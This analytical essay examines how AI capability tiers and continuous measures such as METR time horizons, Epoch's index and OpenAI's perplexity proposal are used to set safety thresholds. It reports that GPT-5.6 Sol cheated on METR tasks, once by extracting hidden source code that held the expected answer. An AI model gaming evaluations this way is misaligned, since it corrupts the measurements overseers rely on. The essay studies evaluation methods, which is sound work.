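| 0.92 | 27.6 | 8% |
| 0.94 | 28.2 | 16% |
| 0.96 | 28.8 | 29% |
| 0.98 | 29.4 | 55% |

On a 30-step task in which every step must be correct, raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.98 adds an average of 2.4 correct steps but makes success about 13 times as likely. If a tier began at a 50% success rate, a system with an accuracy of 0.975 would fall below it and one with 0.98 would be above it. On a five-step task, the same improvement from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the success rate from 59% to 90%, which looks much less like the arrival of a new ability.

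The jump is still real. An attacker who needs all 30 steps gains nothing from a system that reliably completes 27, so the success rate on the whole task is the better measure of danger. Accuracy per step gives better warning because it rises visibly while the success rate is still low, and an evaluator who reports only whether the system passed the whole task misses that warning.

The jump may also come from the software around a model. If an agent noticed every mistake and could retry each step once, its accuracy on each step would rise from 0.90 to 1 − 0.10² = 0.99. Its chance of completing the task would then rise from 4% to 74%, which would move it across the line without any improvement to the model.

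### The emergent-abilities dispute

Researchers had a similar argument about language models between 2022 and 2024. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. Simply extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then did much better. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, a tier might mark a real change in kind, but developers would have little warning.

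Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, a smaller version of the 30-step problem. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh metric.

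Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their original paper but thought it incomplete. Some later work supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and this pattern remained with continuous metrics.

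Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to get some warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would succeed without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. But Schaeffer and a larger team found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because the score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

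The scoring therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Developers may not anticipate an ability even when it improves smoothly, so they need to track partial success on the ability that worries them.

### A one-time jump or a steeper slope

Even when a measure is continuous, a jump can be hard to interpret at first. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but said it could not publish the supporting details. According to Mowshowitz, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the leap disappeared when he compared models from all developers, because Claude had only caught up with OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz thought that a comparison with earlier Claude models was a better guide to Claude's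 future, and that it did show a break in the trend.

Seven months later, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that a "change of slope" now fitted its scores better than the one-time jump it had previously reported.

It can take months to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of growth. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year. After six months, it would be 10 points higher whether it had jumped by 5 points on top of its normal growth or had grown at twice the normal rate. After a year, it would be 15 points higher with the jump and 20 with the faster growth. A company whose models crossed a threshold during the first six months would know that they had improved, but not how soon they would reach the next threshold.

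### How tiers have fared so far

Anthropic's experience with autonomous replication is evidence against treating a tier as a prediction of danger. In 2024 the company downgraded its autonomous replication threshold to a checkpoint because the ability, at the level it had chosen, turned out not to require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic learned this by analyzing the threat more carefully, and could not have learned it from the tier itself.

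OpenAI's cyber tiers show how little one can learn from a scale about when models will reach the next level. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, about 26 months after the first version of its framework. It declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, just under seven months later. Someone who expected the step from High to Critical to take as long as the step to High would have predicted a Critical model in early 2028.

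The seven months don't reliably measure the distance between the tiers either. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so a company that waited for firmer evidence might have recorded a shorter gap. One interval at one company is also weak evidence of how long the next will be.

The tier predicted fairly well that OpenAI would restrict access to Astra and monitor it more closely, because the company had tied these measures to the threshold. It predicted the models' behaviour less well, since Astra left alone the decoys that the lower-tier GPT-5.6 Sol had often attacked.

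Tiers at different companies are also hard to compare. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, but Anthropic keeps it below its second cyber tier. That tier requires a model to run cyber operations completely autonomously and to develop new forms of attack. The models may still differ considerably, because a saturated test can't show how they differ. But an outsider who knew only the two labels could not tell how much of the difference between the labels came from the models and how much from the companies' definitions.

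### Anthropic's determination of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, one day after releasing a model that it said did not meet that threshold. The company based this decision on a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not on any model's ability to replace its researchers.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions for a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to apply, so it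 does not have to wait for one to occur.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey behind the conclusion was weak evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

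In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The threshold separates research that is 1.97 times as fast from research that is twice as fast, although the two are practically the same.

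On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason not to measure progress by reported productivity.

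Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

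Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing to say it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner traces how the wording changed. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The amendment of 10 November also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the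 threshold.

The system card and the prospectus are compatible, because the card assesses one model and the prospectus assesses the direction of the company's research. But the label now describes that research rather than a system, so knowing that Anthropic has met its threshold is not enough to identify which models need stronger safeguards.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as meeting the threshold. He cites an estimated acceleration factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave a factor of at least 2. He is right that Anthropic can't be confident from these figures that the factor is below 2. But the company can still say that it is probably below 2, and it acknowledged its uncertainty. His stronger argument is that Anthropic expected the doubling, and that expecting it is enough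 under the company's own rule.

He also suspects that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to keep it below the threshold. His evidence is that METR tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. This is consistent with his suspicion but far from proves it.

The uncertainty matters more for classification than for the choice of safeguards. If there is a 32% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, a fully effective safeguard is worth having whenever the loss from leaving such a model unprotected would be more than about three times the safeguard's cost. Anthropic could therefore reasonably have said that Mythos 5.2 probably fell short of the threshold and still protected it as though it had crossed.

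Before it could assign the tier in this case, Anthropic had to judge whether automation was causing the acceleration and whether the acceleration would continue. The crossing is therefore not independent evidence that progress will speed up, because it depends partly on Anthropic's own forecast.

Outsiders cannot easily check that forecast. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker one for withholding a date and an expected range for the acceleration.

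It was also unclear at first what the determination would change. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. For this threshold, Anthropic had planned ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and comprehensive logs of its critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. In October, the company had already completed another planned measure, on finding jailbreaks. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

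### Tiers as decision rules

Defenders of tiers can reply that a tier is a decision rule and shouldn't be judged as a scientific theory. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could deploy or store a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds. If the model had crossed one, the company had to have the required safeguards in place and complete a follow-up assessment. It didn't have to know why the model was capable or when a stronger one would arrive to apply this rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old policy "a binary trigger".

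The fair way to judge such a rule is by the decisions it produces. When Anthropic reviewed its old policy in 2026, it said that having to put safeguards in place by a certain point had made their importance clear to a growing organisation and sped up progress. Anthropic was assessing itself, but the benefit it describes is real and doesn't depend on the tier explaining anything.

The defence works best when the safeguard is ready and evaluators can detect in time that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 came close to this, because the company had the protections ready before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic could act without a theory of how biological knowledge develops in language models.

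But even a perfectly applied decision rule brings no benefit if systems above the line are no more dangerous than systems below it. This is why the defence can't justify the original replication threshold. Evaluators also have to notice when a system crosses the line. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic warned investors that unexpected capabilities may remain undiscovered until a deployed model has caused a significant safety incident.

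The defence is weakest when safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose an index of a dangerous ability rises by one point a month, evaluations take two months, and the safeguard takes another four. The developer has to start evaluations six points below the threshold to be ready in time. If progress doubles to two points a month and the developer still starts six points below, the system will cross the threshold after three months and remain without the safeguard for another three. The developer would need to start 12 points below, and it has to forecast the rate of progress to know that.

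## Continuous measures of capability

To forecast when a system will cross a threshold, a developer needs a scale that shows how far away the threshold is and how fast systems are approaching it. Researchers have therefore built continuous measures. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Other measures combine many benchmark scores into one index or record how well a model predicts text. These measures describe progress in more detail than tiers do, but a company deciding whether to release a model still has to decide what score is too high.

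### How METR measures a time horizon

To find out how long its tasks take people, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate.

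An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each scored as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check any runs that look like cheating.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. METR (2026) gives the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions. In a slightly simpler form, it is

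P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The agent has about an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance differs from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

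### What the slope means

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The horizon for any success rate p is

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With h = 289 minutes, t_p = 27 minutes and p = 0.8, the slope is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Because the curve is shallow, Opus 4.5 would still complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. If the slope were twice as steep and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be 88 minutes instead of 27. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in reliability.

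The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability. He is right if the question is whether a company can leave an agent to do a job unsupervised. An attacker who can try many times may need much less reliability. But retrying would not always help, because GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt.

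METR does not report horizons at 99%, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few faulty ones. The 80% horizons are also sensitive, because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and those failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. METR also corrected an error in March 2026 that had made all its curves slightly too shallow, and the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates that correction.

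### From a trend to a date

If horizons double at a constant rate, the time a model series needs to get from its present horizon h to a threshold T is

lead time = doubling time × log₂(T / h)

Going from 4 hours to 32 hours takes three doublings. The table shows how long that would take at three rates, and the horizon at which a developer would have to start work on a safeguard that takes six months to build.

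| Doubling time | From 4 to 32 hours | Horizon at which to start a six-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 9 months | 7.7 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 11.3 hours |
| 7 months | 21 months | 17.7 hours |

A developer who planned for a doubling time of seven months, when it was actually 89 days, would start when the threshold was only about two and a half months away.

These rates come from one organisation using the same method. In its January release of a larger suite, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, which it rounds to seven months, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The shorter periods are more relevant if progress has sped up for good, but they contain fewer models. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate, as the old suite had put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days. A developer for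 whom being late would be much worse than being early should plan on the shortest plausible doubling time.

Newer models can also exceed the trend set by earlier ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, which kept a similar series for cyber tasks, reported in May 2026 that the latest models were above its trend. Anyone who had used that trend to schedule safeguards would have been late. The institute could still check the forecast against the results and see that it had failed, which isn't possible with a scale that makes no forecast.

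### Where the measurement runs out

METR could not directly test whether a model had reached the 32-hour threshold in the example above, because its suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. Of the 228 tasks in the larger suite, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

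The uncertainty is already large below that limit. The journalist Timothy Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or nearly a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the model's estimated horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

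Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

Horizon estimates can also depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when METR excluded those attempts,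 and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, and counting it as a success can credit it with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. If a law required a safeguard at 16 hours, whether Sol needed it would depend on how cheating was scored.

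METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR therefore could not determine Sol's tier from the most fine-grained measure and had to use expert judgment.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unrealistic, and the human sample too small and biased, for the results to show much about AI replacing workers. METR concedes that its tasks involve no coordination with other agents and seldom penalize mistakes, and that its contractors probably take longer than professionals who already know a project.

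How much these faults matter depends on whether they change with task length. If METR overstated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Models would reach a 32-hour threshold one doubling time later than METR's figures implied. But if unrealistic tasks favour AI more as they get longer, the trend is too steep. Naam makes this more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

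METR has tried to test abilities that are harder to check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Naam's concern, although a model that is bad at choosing research questions could still be very good at breaking into computers. A horizon based on checkable tasks may be a better guide to the danger of hacking than to the automation of research.

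### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon depends on one suite of tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from educational testing. Epoch assumes that each model has a single ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It expects a model's score to be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

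Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the available scores. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. Models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. When models saturate an old benchmark, newer and harder ones can extend the scale.

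Like Zhu's factor, the index can rank general-purpose models but cannot show whether a model has a particular dangerous skill. Its units are also arbitrary. Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a "good y-axis", meaning an interval scale, where each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement. An extra ten points on Epoch's index corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of success on a benchmark, but not to a fixed increase in usefulness or danger.

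Lewis's objection matters for forecasting because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Suppose models' time horizon rises from two hours in January to four in May. It will reach 32 hours after another 12 months if it keeps doubling every four months, but after another 56 months if it keeps gaining two hours every four months. Evidence can help to choose between these patterns, and METR found that exponential growth fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth did. But the scale cannot guarantee that this past pattern will continue.

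### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on AI development on a continuous measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea in a statement at the end of the month. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and favoured using it alongside other evaluations.

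As a language model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, which is the figure OpenAI reports, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that its models have not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, this means that the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40%. The model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

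Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, with others to follow, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. He expects new "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

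Perplexity is an attractive measure because it has remained informative since GPT-2, while models have outgrown one set of benchmarks after another. It also reflects better algorithms, which a threshold based on training compute misses. Developers can measure it before they know what a new model can do, so a limit based on perplexity could apply to dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

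That last advantage is also a weakness. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. A limit of 0.70 would therefore rest on the expectation that something important happens near that score, with no threat model specifying what. Such a limit might still be a sensible precaution, but it would be hard to justify to a developer who had to stop there.

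Pachocki himself lists four difficulties. One is that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and another is that it ignores much of what happens after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and from training done after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score might hardly have restrained that progress.

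Pachocki also warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different test data and training data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 per token with tokens averaging four bytes of text, and another has a loss of 0.90 with tokens averaging five. The second looks worse, but its loss per byte is 0.18, against 0.20 for the first. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested reporting a per-byte measure for this reason. Microsoft avoided the problem with MAI-2 Base because the model uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and Microsoft got permission to use OpenAI's test data. The model scored 0.819, which Suleyman says is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two pretrained models are therefore comparable on OpenAI's code, but the products the companies build from them may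 not be.

The last difficulty is that some text is inherently unpredictable, so a model's score has a floor, and nobody knows what it is. If the floor for OpenAI's data were 0.60, improving from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove about 5% of the avoidable error, while improving from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains in intelligence between safety reviews.

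Enforcing the limit would bring further problems. According to Infocom, citing TechCrunch, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from private code. A shared public test would fix this, but developers could then train on the answers or leave out training data that resembled the test. Leaving out that data would worsen a model's score, keeping it within the limit, without weakening it as much elsewhere. The proposed "other evaluations" would have to detect this, and companies would need to agree on those too.

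### Whether the cut-off disappears

OpenAI's proposal is still a system of tiers, because a developer whose model crosses a set limit needs better monitoring before it can proceed. The continuous measure adds information about how far a model is from that limit.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling in the pace of progress, is also a cut-off on a continuous scale. Estimates such as 1.88 and 1.97 did not settle the argument over whether the company had crossed it, but they let outsiders see that the company was close to the threshold. Outsiders would not have known this if the company had said only that it was below the threshold.

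The speed-up also depends on how long researchers wait for their experiments. If AI makes people s times as fast but waiting takes up a fraction w of the original project time, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − w) / s + w)

If researchers spend half their time waiting, working 12 times as fast for the rest of it makes their research 1.85 times as fast overall, and no increase in their working speed could bring that figure to 2. If they spend 40% of their time waiting, the same 12-fold gain makes their research 2.2 times as fast. The same model could therefore fall on different sides of Anthropic's threshold at two companies with different amounts of computing power, so research speed-up measures the company using the AI more than the AI itself.

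Outside evaluators also use cut-offs. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether AI research at Anthropic would be "dramatically accelerated" by the model, and whether AI had already sped up research that much during the model's development. "Dramatically" sets a cut-off for the speed-up, but less precisely than a number would.

Sometimes a measure suggests where to draw a line. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and people get the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 there for each 1% gain in speed, and six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The crossover has an economic meaning that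 a threshold of, say, 16 hours lacks. But it depends on METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, and the point at which AI becomes cheaper than people need not be the point at which it becomes dangerous.

Some safeguards do not need a cut-off because they can be applied in degrees. A company could require people to review a share 1 − 1/s of the research code that AI writes, where s is now the overall speed-up. They would review 33% at a speed-up of 1.5, 49% at 1.97, 50% at 2 and 67% at 3. Near a speed-up of 2, a measurement error of 0.03 would change the amount of review by less than one percentage point, whereas with a cut-off of 2 the same error could determine whether any review took place. The company would also gain little by deliberately making its estimate slightly too low.

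Someone still has to use judgement to choose the formula for this graded rule. The rule is also more exposed to Lewis's objection than a cut-off is, because it needs meaningful distances between scores as well as a correct ranking, while a cut-off needs only a correct ranking near the line. For example, replacing a scale in hours with its base-2 logarithm changes a threshold of 8 to 3 but leaves exactly the same models above it. A safeguard that grows in proportion to the score, however, would grow at a very different rate on the two scales.

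Many decisions about AI systems have only two options, such as whether to publish a model's weights or whether to connect a training run to the live internet. These decisions need a threshold, but it can change. If developers publish each model's scores and margins of error along with its capability level, a regulator who finds the threshold too high can lower it and see which existing models are affected without retesting them.

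## Measures based on tasks and deployment

A high score on a general index does not show that a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index. The score also does not measure how much damage a mistake in that job would do, which depends on what the model can access and who checks its work. Other measures therefore describe the task or the deployment as well as the model.

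### Ability profiles

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that benchmark averages don't account for differences in difficulty between questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but a forecast based on that average would give it the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest. The paper's method rates what each question demands, estimates what each model can do, and compares the two.

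The ratings come from 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". In one psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

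Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They also had five people rate a sample and agree on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus, so it applies the rubrics much as people do. The ratings must also predict which questions a model gets right before we can conclude that the rubrics capture what makes questions hard for AI.

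To estimate a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues first run it on the questions. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, so a failure probably reflects the ability they want to measure. They then fit an S-shaped curve of success rate against demand. The model's ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, as with METR's 50% time horizon.

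Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 in natural science by this method. It averaged 62% on the roughly 3,800 questions used for the estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. The estimate also uses only that model's results, whereas scores on Epoch's index can change when Epoch adds other models.

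The model's profile is the full list of its 18 abilities. With a profile, nobody has to choose between the minimum, the mean and the maximum in advance, because the task determines which abilities matter. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system's average ability is 2.25, which exceeds the average demand of 1.25. But its developer can see from the profile that it will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the task needs 4.

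Forecasts come from a small statistical model, called an assessor, trained separately for each of 15 language models. The assessor uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the language model will answer correctly. On new questions from familiar tasks, the assessors distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best of the other predictors tested, which included fine-tuned language models. The assessors were considerably better calibrated, which means that when they predicted a 70% chance of success, the model succeeded closer to 70% of the time. On new tasks and benchmarks, their predictions were substantially better than those of the best alternative.

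Calibration matters for safety because the decision to add a safeguard depends on a probability multiplied by a loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest using forecasts of model performance to choose which model should handle a task, or to reject a task in advance if failure would do harm.

The profiles also come closer than tiers to explaining performance. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. Developers can change both size and training.

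The evidence comes from text questions, though, most of them factual, and an agent that works for hours faces different problems. Most of the benchmarks don't test the ability to model other minds, which manipulation would require. None of the 18 scales is specific to hacking or weapons, although Zhou and colleagues say that others can add scales relevant to safety. The curve treats the levels as evenly spaced, so Lewis's objection to measures of capability applies here too. The scales have no upper limit, but the ratings stop at "5 or above". Evaluators would need harder questions to measure the ability of a model that got most of the questions at that level right.

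A later paper, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of test questions so that evaluations need less computing power. This suggests that other researchers find the ratings usable, but the paper does not test whether a profile predicts how a deployed agent will perform.

### Agent profiles

An ability profile describes a model before anyone has given it tools or a job. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the whole agent, using four properties drawn from a comparison of seven computer science definitions of an AI agent. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, efficacy is how much the agent can affect the world, goal complexity is how complicated its aims can be, and generality is how many domains it can work in. An assessor grades the agent on each property and reports all four grades without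 combining them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaGo and a Waymo car both choose their own actions within one narrow job, so a rule based on autonomy or generality might treat them much alike. But they differ in efficacy, because AlphaGo can only place stones on a board while the car can hit a pedestrian.

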